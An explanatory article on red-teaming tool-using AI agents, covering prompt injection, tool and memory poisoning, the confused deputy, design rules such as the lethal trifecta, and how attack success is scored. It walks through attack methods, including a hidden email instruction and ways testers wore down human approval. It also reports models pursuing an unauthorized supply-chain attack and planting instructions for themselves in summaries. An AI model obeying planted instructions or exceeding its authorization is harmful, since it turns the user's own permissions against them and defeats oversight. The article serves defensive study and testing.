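# Red-teaming AI agents that use tools: the attack surface and what testing has found

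## How a tool-using agent works and how text can steer it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software lets the model call tools (to search a mailbox, open a web page, run a program or pay an invoice), gives it the results, and repeats until the task is complete. A chatbot without tools lists steps for the user to carry out (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), whereas an agent carries them out itself, usually with the permissions of the person it works for.

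The text an agent reads is a security matter because someone who gets the right words in front of the model may be able to send the user's mail or delete the user's files without logging in. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system under agreed rules to find its failures, has therefore had to change along with the systems. Chu (2026) writes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a plain language model takes one input and gives one output, so a filter at each end covers it, whereas an agent keeps a memory, makes plans and uses privileged tools, and can cause harm through a series of actions that were each permitted.

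### One cycle of the loop

Two things do the work: the model, and the agent framework, which is all the software around it. One cycle runs as follows.

1. The framework assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will read at this step. The context holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, earlier messages and the results of earlier tool calls.
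2. The model reads the context and emits either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments.
3. The framework checks the call against whatever permissions it enforces, then executes it. Until this moment the call is only text.
4. The framework adds the result to the context, and the next cycle begins.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, write the same loop as three functions. Let c be the context and o the state of the outside world: the inbox, the calendar, the file system. The model picks an action from the context alone, a = T_LLM(c). The framework then updates both halves:

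(c, o) → (T_int(a, c), T_ext(a, o))

Here T_int adds the tools' output to the context c, and T_ext applies the action's effects outside the agent. T_LLM takes only c as its argument, so any information the model has about who wrote a passage must come from c. Because c accumulates, a sentence from a web page retrieved at the third step may still be there at the thirtieth, when the agent is about to send something.

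Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tools that separate servers offer. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which accompanied the fifth version of the standard, developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool use, a server answers a request for its list of tools with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the expected arguments for each one. An invented tool for handling email would look like this:

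```json
{
  "name": "mark_as_read",
  "description": "Mark one email in the inbox as read",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "message_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["message_id"]
  }
}
```

When the model decides to use the tool, the framework sends the server a request of this shape:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "mark_as_read",
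    "arguments": { "message_id": "m-204" }
  }
}
```

The server does the work and returns a result, in this case perhaps a line of text confirming the change. The model chooses a tool largely by reading its description, which is therefore also text in the context. A hostile server can hide instructions there, an attack researchers call tool poisoning. The specification is fairly lenient about oversight. It says that a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call, and it leaves the design of the interface to whoever builds the application.

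### Why instructions and data arrive as one sequence

Software converts the context into a single sequence of tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number, before the model processes it. The model predicts the next token from the sequence so far, appends it, and predicts again. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email all enter the model as parts of this same sequence.

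Frameworks label the boundaries between parts of the context, such as the start of the user's turn or the result of a tool call. But the labels are also tokens, and the model learns in training how much weight to give them. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), no cryptographic barrier separates instructions from data inside the context, and the model settles conflicts between them by learned rules of thumb.

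Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older software problem that developers have largely solved. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never parses the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent second channel. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this comparison in December 2025, and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". The agency concluded that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

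Training can make a model much less likely to follow an instruction that appears in the wrong place, but whether an attack works is still a matter of probability. This is why testers report success rates and why a single refused attack proves little.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Simon Willison, a software developer, popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. He had been experimenting with applications built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and found that text submitted for translation could make the model reveal the application's own prompt instead of translating the text.

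Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published a systematic test, *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of examples and put hostile text in the slot meant for the user's text. Each prompt was in effect a small application, such as a grammar corrector. They tried two attacks: goal hijacking, which makes the model drop its task and print a string the attacker chose, and prompt leaking, which makes it disclose the application's instructions. Their reported success rates reached 58.6% for hijacking, or about 20 of the 35 applications, and 23.6% for leaking, or about eight.

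Hijacking succeeded 70% of the time when the target string was harmless and 49.3% of the time when it was violent. Across five versions of GPT-3, success rates ranged from 13.8% on the smallest to 58.6% on the newest. This doesn't establish that more capable models are generally easier to hijack, because the rates did not rise steadily (the three models in between scored 29.5%, 23.8% and 30.5%) and all five models came from one family.

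In these tests the attacker typed the hostile text directly into the application, which is called direct prompt injection, and could at worst make it say something embarrassing or reveal its prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) examined an attack it named indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working for its user.

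They tested the idea on mock applications built on GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model, with tools for searching, fetching web pages, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and storing notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real person. In one demonstration an incoming email led the mock assistant to read the address book and forward the same message to the contacts in it, the behaviour of a computer worm. In another the assistant saved part of the planted text to its notes, and after a reset it fell under the text's influence again as soon as the user asked it to read them. (The payload made it talk like a pirate.)

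The team also tested a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by opening local web pages whose hidden comments contained instructions. The chatbot followed the instructions, although Microsoft's filters blocked the same wording when a user typed it directly.

Greshake and colleagues showed that the attack is possible but did not measure how often it succeeds. They considered a success rate hard to define for a conversation that changes as it goes, and left the measurement to later work. They did report that their planted texts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. The injections were much less effective against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and lost most of their effect inside larger programs.

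Jailbreaking is closely related to both attacks, and writers define the difference in different ways. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines injection as overriding a developer's instructions and jailbreaking as maliciously prompting a model when no developer's instructions are involved. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* classifies an attack as injection if it aims to hijack the task, and as jailbreaking if it aims to get past the safety rules and produce forbidden content. For an agent with access to somebody's accounts, it is more useful to distinguish attacks by who the attacker and the victim are.

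| Attack | Who writes the hostile text | Whom it is aimed at | Typical aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt injection | The person using the agent | The developer or operator of the application | Replace the application's task or extract its instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who never talks to the agent | The user, or people whose data the user can reach | Make the agent act for the third party |
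| Jailbreaking | Usually the person using the model | The model developer's safety rules | Obtain content or help that the model would refuse |

The rows overlap in practice. A planted email can include a jailbreak if the attacker wants the model to do something it would normally refuse. Greshake and colleagues also describe a case in which a user copies text from a website and pastes it into a chat, unaware that the site has added an instruction to it. The user enters the hostile text but is also the victim, so classifying attacks by who attacks whom puts this case with indirect injection.

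### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and the operating system let it write to files in its own home directory so that it could save them. The company kept its billing file in the same directory, where ordinary users did not have permission to write.

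Then a user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing data. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and nothing in the request recorded which it was using. The case convinced Hardy of the need for capabilities, a design in which a program receives a file's name and the right to use it as one inseparable object.

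An agent that reads email is a deputy of this sort. The user has legitimately given it access to the inbox, a stranger supplies some text, and the agent uses the user's authority for the stranger's purpose. But the compiler could at least distinguish a file name from a command. A language model can mistake the stranger's text for a command, which is why the NCSC calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the NCSC advises judging the potential damage by the agent's tools and assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to them.

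### A planted instruction from start to finish

In this invented example, a user asks an email agent to summarise the urgent messages in the day's unread mail. The agent has one tool for listing unread messages, another for opening a message, and the mark_as_read tool shown earlier. There are three unread messages: a notice from the building manager that the water will be off tomorrow morning, a colleague's question about a deadline, and a flyer from an unknown sender. The flyer's sender has added a sentence at the bottom, in white type on a white background, asking AI assistants to mark the building manager's message as read.

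| Cycle | What the model emits | What the framework does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A call to list unread mail | Adds three senders, subject lines and message numbers to the context |
| 2 | A call to open the flyer | Adds the flyer's full text, hidden sentence included |
| 3 | A call to mark the notice as read | Executes the call and adds the confirmation |
| 4 | A call to open the colleague's question | Adds its text |
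| 5 | A summary with one urgent item, the deadline | Shows the summary to the user |

The notice about the water no longer counts as unread, so the summary leaves it out and the user misses it. The call in the third cycle is well formed and runs with the user's own permissions, so nobody has to steal a password or exploit a bug in the mail software.

Several parties had a chance to notice, at different moments:

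- **The mail provider**, on delivery. White text on white is easy for software to detect, though plenty of harmless marketing email contains hidden text too.
- **The model**, on reading the flyer in cycle 2. It could have treated the sentence as part of what the flyer contained, and perhaps mentioned it in the summary.
- **The framework**, twice. The specification of the Model Context Protocol advises clients to validate tool results before passing them to the model, which applies at the end of cycle 2. At the start of cycle 3, the framework could have compared the call with the request: a summary requires no change to the mailbox.
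- **The user**, in cycle 3, if the framework had asked for confirmation. The same specification recommends such prompts for sensitive operations, but few designers would class marking an email as read among them. After that, only the log of tool calls or a look through the inbox would have shown the change.

The server behind the mark_as_read tool had next to nothing to go on. It received a valid request under valid credentials.

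The framework's check before cycle 3 would have stopped the attack in this example, but such a check is harder to get right when the user's request is looser. If the user had said "deal with my inbox", marking a message as read would be ordinary, and the call would look identical whether the idea came from the user or from the flyer. Zhang and colleagues call this the source-attribution problem. They count an attack as successful only once the harmful action takes effect outside the agent, and they separately record whether an undefended agent proposed it. If the framework had blocked the call in cycle 3, the notice would have stayed unread, even though the model had already followed the flyer's instruction.

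## Where an attacker can reach an agent

The flyer in the email example reached the agent through a tool result. An agent has at least seven other places where someone's words or code can change what it does, and anyone who understands the loop can list them without an experiment.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | How long the influence lasts | What it can cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User messages | The user, or someone who gets the user to paste text | The conversation | Breaches of the operator's rules; disclosure of how the system works |
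| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | Every session that has the tool switched on | Misuse of that tool and of the others beside it |
| Tool results | Anyone who can send mail, edit a page or file a ticket that the agent reads | Usually until the session ends | Any action the agent's tools allow |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the collection | As long as the document stays there | The same, whenever a question brings the document up |
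| Stored memory | The agent itself, under someone's influence | Until somebody deletes the entry | Actions in later, unrelated sessions |
| Configuration and skill files | The user, colleagues on a project, publishers of add-ons | As long as the file stays installed | Lasting changes in behaviour; running of bundled code |
| Messages from other agents | Another agent that an attacker has influenced | The shared task, or longer if the recipient saves the message | Use of the receiving agent's permissions |
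| The code that dispatches calls | Anyone who can reach it over a network or exploit a bug in it | Until the operator closes the hole | Tool calls that the model never made |

Chu ranks the sources of instructions in a typical deployment: the developer first, then the operator who runs the application, then the user, and last the environment, which is everything that tools return. A user who types something hostile is mostly attacking the operator, since the user could already read the mail and delete the files. But a user's questions can also prepare a worse attack. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of the company's red-team work, reports that many of the most damaging attack chains depended on first extracting details of the system's design, and that testers often got them just by asking. Such details can include the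 names of the system's tools and the rules for when it asks a human to approve something.

The descriptions of all an agent's tools share the model's context, so a hostile server can use its own tool's description to tell the model how to use a trusted tool. Microsoft notes that this changes the agent's behaviour without altering any program file, so a scanner for malicious code has little to detect. The company advises operators to fix the version of each description and watch for changes, since a server may change the text after it has been approved.

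Tool results are the entry point open to the most people. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists the sources that expose the company's browser agent: emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. Agents that operate a screen can also be attacked through pictures, including text too small for a person to read and buttons outside the visible part of the window. According to Chu, most agents in effect treat what the environment returns as authoritative although it is the least trusted source, and every attack on the tool layer in the survey results from this mistake.

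Many organisations also let agents search a collection of documents, such as an internal wiki or old support tickets. The framework looks for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the context. An attacker can plant a document once and wait, but has to guess what people will ask about, because only passages that resemble a question reach the model.

An outsider usually can't write to an agent's stored memory directly and has to get the agent to do so. Chu explains that this is hard to trace afterwards because the planting looks like an ordinary save, the harm begins with an ordinary lookup, and no single session contains evidence of both. One attack in the survey, called MINJA, planted memories through queries alone with 98.2% success, though a complete attack also requires the agent to look up the planted memory later. Summaries can also carry planted instructions. When the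 context grows too long, many frameworks have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, describes a report from OpenAI that some of its models, during training, had planted instructions for themselves in these summaries, with no outside attacker involved.

Configuration files hold standing instructions that an agent reads when it starts work, and in a shared software project any contributor may be able to edit them. *APEX* (2026), a paper on defending agents, describes skills as packages that combine written instructions with programs the agent can run. People publish skills for others to install. Microsoft cites 336 malicious plugins in the skills marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026. Some were password-stealing programs disguised as trading bots.

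Larger systems divide work among several agents, with an orchestrator assigning the tasks. An agent under an attacker's influence can claim an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and an orchestrator that doesn't check the claim may act on it, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

The code that dispatches tool calls is the one place where an attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model. Someone who can reach that code, or forge a tool call that it accepts, can use the tools directly, and training the model does not prevent this.

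### Two rules about combining tools

Most of these entry points have to stay open for agents to do their jobs. An email agent, for example, has to read email. Two widely cited rules therefore limit which capabilities an agent may combine.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. This theft fails if any of them is missing. The outward channel is harder to close than it looks, because a web address can carry stolen text whether a tool requests the address, the application loads an image from it, or the user clicks a link to it.

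A single tool can have all three properties. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues that strangers had filed on public projects, read the user's private code, and publish changes where those strangers could see them. He also lists 14 earlier cases of this kind of theft in AI products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws on his list, usually by blocking the channel that could send data out. But no single vendor can do this when users combine tools from different suppliers.

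Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadened the list. Under this rule an agent may have at most two of the following properties in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta modelled its rule on one from the Chromium browser project. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the 2019 original, under which programmers should pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

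Meta applies its rule to a hypothetical email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. The developer can limit the assistant to mail from trusted senders (removing A), run it in a test environment with no real data (removing B), or allow it to send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft (restricting C). An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. It could browse the web without access to internal systems, then gain that access and permanently lose the ability to communicate.

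This hypothetical example shows where the two rules differ. A choir keeps twenty years of concert photographs in a shared online folder, and any guest can upload to it. The choir's secretary uses an agent to sort the uploads and could set it up in several ways.

| What the agent can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What a planted instruction could achieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read uploads and the secretary's private files; send email | All three properties | A, B and C, so it needs supervision | Mail the private files to a stranger |
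| Read and delete uploads and private files; send nothing | Two of three | A, B and C, so it needs supervision | Delete the private files |
| Read and delete files in the shared folder only; send nothing | One of three | A and C, so it may run alone | Delete the photographs |
| Read uploads and private files; answer the secretary in plain text | Two of three | A and B, so it may run alone | Give the secretary a false answer |

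Willison's trifecta test does not flag an agent that can delete private files but can't send them anywhere. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that the test covers only data theft, and welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers actions that change state.

Neither rule flags the agent that works only in the shared folder. It sees nothing confidential and can't send anything, yet the choir could lose its photographs because of one sentence in a guest's upload. Meta could answer that B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so a folder that people would miss belongs under B, and the rule does require supervision. But someone first has to work out which files people would miss, and a folder of old photographs is easy to overlook.

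A different principle handles this case better. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC post from December 2025, David C passes on a suggestion from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A guest can add photographs but can't delete other people's, so an agent that has just read a guest's upload shouldn't be able to delete other people's photographs either, even if no one has thought much about the folder's value.

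The Rule of Two has other gaps. It applies to one session and treats a fresh context as a clean start, but an agent with stored memory may pick up a planted instruction in a session where it can only read and carry it into one where it can send data. The rule also relies on supervision when an agent needs all three properties, and Microsoft found that getting past human approval was the failure its red team exploited most consistently. Testers wore people down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and says its rule does not cover lesser harms such as misinformation in an answer.

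An attack can cause harm without going beyond what the user authorised. *APEX* divides successful attacks into three groups: those that cause an action the user never authorised, those in which an authorised action uses information it shouldn't, and those in which both the action and the information are authorised but the result is still harmful. An example of the third group is that if a user asks an agent to answer an email based on its thread, an attacker who wrote the thread can influence the reply without breaking any permission. The paper excludes such cases from its defence on the ground that they need a policy specific to the task.

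### Whether developers can remove injection from the model

All these rules assume that planted text will sometimes work. In December 2025 the NCSC and OpenAI both wrote that this will probably remain true, though they gave different reasons.

Language models don't inherently separate instructions from data. David C's post gives this as the reason the NCSC doubts that developers will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Developers can filter for attacks, train the model to rank instructions above data, or mark which passages are data, but none of these methods builds the missing boundary into the technology itself. David C advises designers to limit an agent's actions with ordinary, predictable software, and to reconsider using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

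OpenAI argues that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" because attackers adapt to each new defence. But it argues that training can greatly reduce the danger. The company built an automated attacker to search for injections that work against its browser agent, and it trains new versions of the agent to resist them.

The two organisations agree that the attack success rate won't fall to zero, but disagree about how much a low rate is worth. David C's claim about elimination assumes that models will keep reading everything as one sequence with no enforced boundary, which is true of today's models but may not be true of future ones. The advice to limit the agent's actions also assumes that attackers can find the wordings that still work with no more effort than they are willing to spend.

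The case for relying on training rests on two premises. First, the attacks a company finds in-house must resemble those that outsiders will invent, since the model learns to resist what it trained on. OpenAI gives some reason to expect this. Its automated attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and has more computing power than most of them. Second, a low success rate must mean little harm, which depends on the number of attempts. If one planted email in a thousand succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a thousand has about a 63% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.999^1000). Copies of the same model also serve many users, so wording that works on one user's agent may well work on others.

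A low attack success rate may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a message marked as read, but it's a poor safeguard for an agent that can empty a bank account. OpenAI itself advises users to limit which accounts the agent can enter, check requests for confirmation carefully and avoid broad instructions. Willison argues that a product that stops 95% of attacks would get a failing grade in web security.

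### How the main classifications sort the risks

Several groups have tried to classify these dangers. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, is known for its top-ten lists of software risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a list for agents, written with help from hundreds of contributors. Its categories are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoning of memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. The announcement names an incident for six of the ten. The four without one include cascading failures and insecure communication between agents.

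Microsoft's taxonomy classifies the ways a system fails. Its red team based the first version, in April 2025, on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling with other companies and some early experience of its own. The June 2026 version adds seven categories, after the team spent a year attacking deployed agents. One of them, session context contamination, covers material that enters early in a session and biases later steps without making any single step look suspicious.

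Chu's survey classifies attacks by the component they target and by when the harm occurs. It divides the components into seven layers: the model, its planning, its memory, its tools, its interactions with other agents, the surrounding market of packages and servers, and governance. It also assigns each attack to one of four time classes, depending on whether the harm occurs within a single model call, later in the same session, in a different session, or independently of sessions, as with a trigger hidden in the model during training.

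| Attack | OWASP category | Microsoft failure mode | Layer and delay in the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An email redirects the agent | Goal hijacking | Cross-domain prompt injection | Tools; immediate |
| A tool description contains hidden orders | Supply-chain weaknesses | MCP and plugin abuse | Packages and servers; often immediate |
| Planted text ends up in memory | Poisoning of memory and context | Memory poisoning | Memory; a later session |
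| One agent lies to another about its permissions | Insecure communication between agents | Inter-agent trust escalation | Dealings between agents; often the same session |

The layers help in deciding where to put a control. Chu compares two real incidents. In one, a server for the email service Postmark secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, a project file made GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code. An older OWASP list puts both under insecure plugin design, but the first calls for checks on what people install and the second for isolating what tools return.

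Chu also offers a proof that a control at one layer can't detect an attack at another. The proof assumes that the control reads only its own layer and that the attack leaves no trace there, so the result follows almost by definition. Real attacks often leave traces in more than one layer. For example, a document that poisons an agent's memory usually passes through a tool result first, where a filter might catch it.

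The survey's counts show how much research each type of attack has received, but are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Chu placed 116 papers on a grid of 28 cells, with some papers in more than one cell, for 144 entries in all. The six cells for slow attacks on the top three layers hold nine entries, or 6.3%, while an even spread would put about 21% there. Seven cells have no published defence, and none of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that work across sessions or lie dormant. One person classified all the papers. The search largely left out conference talks, vendors' advisories and red-team reports, so the gaps may be smaller in practice than on the grid. The claim that the neglected cells hold the most serious threats is Chu's own judgement.

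Lists like these can show that a kind of failure is possible and help a tester find gaps in a plan, but they don't measure how often the failure happens. Microsoft describes frequencies only as "high" or "very high", and even exact figures from its exercises would show how often skilled testers succeeded, not how often criminals try.

OWASP did use incident data in a related list, its August 2026 ranking of risks for all applications built on language models. The project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Cyber Security News reports that the incident data counted for about 25% of the ranking and practitioners' votes for the other 75%. Prompt injection ranked first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would have missed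 the top ten on incidents alone.

OWASP says few clean cases of injection reach a public database because companies work hard to stop it. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it, or if victims recorded the stolen data but never discovered the planted text. Choosing between these explanations would require a rate, which can't be calculated from an incident database because it doesn't record how many agents were running or how much hostile text they read.

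## How a red-team exercise on an agent is set up and scored

In a red-team exercise, the testers launch the attacks themselves, so they can calculate the attack success rate, which an incident database can't provide. This rate still depends on what they attacked, what they counted as a success and how many tries they allowed.

Suppose a developer wants to test the email agent from the earlier example before giving it a tool for sending mail. The exercise could run like this.

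| Step | In the email exercise |
| --- | --- |
| 1. List tools and permissions | List unread mail, open a message, mark it as read, send mail to any address, all with the user's own rights |
| 2. Write the threat model | The attacker can email the user as often as they like, can't see the mailbox, and wants to hide a message or obtain a copy of one |
| 3. Choose harmful outcomes | The building manager's notice ends up marked as read; text from a private message reaches an outside address |
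| 4. Build a safe copy | An invented mailbox and a mail server that records outgoing messages without delivering them |
| 5. Place injection points | The flyer's body, its subject line, the sender's display name |
| 6. Run the attacks | Each user task without an attack, then with each attack, several times over |
| 7. Judge the results | Compare the log of tool calls and the final mailbox with the outcomes in step 3 |
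| 8. Report | A rate for each outcome, the number of attempts, and the logs of the attacks that worked |
| 9. Repair and retest | Limit who can receive mail, then repeat the old attacks and try new ones |

Testers have to define a harmful outcome specifically enough to check. "The agent leaks private data" is too vague, but a program can detect whether a message to an outside address contains a code word that the testers hid in a private email. The threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the exact tool names has an easier job than one who must guess them, and testers who built the system can easily forget that an outsider wouldn't know them.

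The copy of the environment must be isolated from real systems in case the model does something nobody asked for. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a review of one of its own tests, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack that the testers had not authorized. Anthropic reported that the test had run with internet access enabled.

Building the copy is often most of the work, because some popular testing software was designed for models rather than agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT can send a model a long series of prompts and score the replies, but it doesn't natively run an agent or call tools. A language model can simulate the missing tools by generating made-up results. This saves time, though *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026)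 warns that the simulation can't reproduce every side effect of the real software.

Injected text should leave the user's task possible to complete. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues found that some injections in *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark of simulated tasks, overwrote information the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill it was supposed to pay. Even an agent that ignored the attack would have failed the task.

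Testing a memory attack requires at least two sessions, one to plant text in the agent's memory and another to see whether it has any effect. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that AgentDojo can't do this, because it keeps the attack and its effect within one task.

### Where the published guides differ

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang et al., 2025) divides the work into 12 categories of threat, from hijacked permissions to actions that leave no trace, with procedures for each. It leaves threat modelling, risk ranking and repairs to other documents, although its closing outline includes ranking findings by severity and proposing fixes.

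OWASP (2025) organises its guide to testing generative AI by what is being tested: the model, its implementation, the whole system, and its behaviour at run time with people and other agents. The guide also has a chapter on threat modelling. A newer OWASP manual, open for public comment in July 2026, instead follows an attack from start to finish in eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes a reconnaissance phase in which testers work out the system's design from its behaviour, for instance by inferring the model family from how it refuses requests. The last phase covers repairs.

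Testers who start from the developer's list of tools are less likely to overlook one. Starting from outside shows how much a stranger could find out, but testers can't test any tool they don't discover. An exercise with enough time could do both, with the outside attempt first.

The guides also differ in what they measure. Huang asks whether alerts fired and logs recorded the attack, and suggests timing how long defenders take to detect and contain it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far contributed experiments on how to count successful attacks. It had not settled on a method by January 2026, when it asked the public for case studies and practices for measuring and improving the security of agents (Federal Register, 2026).

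### Judging whether an attack worked

A programmatic check is a small program that inspects the tool calls and the final state of the environment. For the flyer attack, it would look for a completed mark_as_read call with the number of the building manager's message. Given the same tool calls and final state, it always returns the same result, regardless of the flyer's wording.

But the check detects only the outcomes its author anticipated. If the flyer causes the agent to leave the notice out of the summary without changing the mailbox, the user still misses the notice, but the check records a failed attack. The check can also record a success that the attack didn't cause, for example if the agent marks every message it opens as read, whether or not it is under attack.

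These mistakes can greatly change a benchmark's results. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined Agent Security Bench, which counted an attack as successful whenever the agent called a tool belonging to the attacker. The benchmark also forced those tools into the set for each subtask, even when the agent had not selected them. Once the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. They also found an overly strict check in AgentDojo. One task was to send a colleague a summary, and the check required exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sent the right summary plus one extra message failed.

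Alternatively, testers can show the agent's final answer to another language model and ask whether the attack succeeded. This judge can handle free text and outcomes that nobody listed in advance. But the final answer is only the agent's account of what it did. In the flyer example, the summary mentions neither the flyer nor the change to the mailbox, so the judge would miss the attack. An agent might also report that it had forwarded a message when the call had failed.

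Giving the judge the full log avoids this but makes judging harder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with three human annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on narrow checks, such as file reading and resource use. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

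*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) found that model judges also misread very short outputs, often taking legitimate one-word answers such as "yes" for signs of an attack, which inflated the measured attack success rate. Simple keyword matching did no better when the attacker's words also appeared in harmless explanations, so the researchers matched whole words under stricter rules. They used a model judge on two other benchmarks, and a manual review of 100 outputs agreed with it closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The judge can also be attacked, since it may read text the attacker wrote. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews several such attacks that reliably change a judge's scores.

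Combining the two methods removes some of these errors. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses true-or-false checks on tool calls wherever it can. When the outcome is free text, the software extracts the relevant field from the log, such as the body of emails sent to one recipient, and gives a model only that field. The model answers one yes-or-no question about it three times, and the majority answer is used.

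In a test on clinical agents, combining two scoring methods caught more faults than any single method, though the faults were planted errors rather than attacks. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted known faults into the logs of agents that handle medical orders. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check. The skipped checks matter for security as well, because an agent can reach the right end state by an unsafe route.

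### How a judge's errors change the rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of these errors. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. The expected result is then:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

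In one example, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successes on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately on each system, since equal overall accuracy doesn't make the comparison fair.

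False positives matter more as agents improve. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge flags every success but also 2% of failures, the measured rate is about 3%, and two of every three reported successes are mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a similar grader, used to test the company's browser agent, that may produce false positives but misses almost no successful attacks. Anthropic calls the result a conservative estimate, which is fair when assessing one model. When comparing two models with low rates, it would be better for people to recheck the flagged runs, which is practical because there are few of them.

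### Why testers also measure task success

An agent that does nothing at all has an attack success rate of zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore recommend that every benchmark report three numbers:

- **Benign utility:** the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack:** the share it completes when the hostile text is present.
- **Attack success rate (ASR):** the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker gets what they want.

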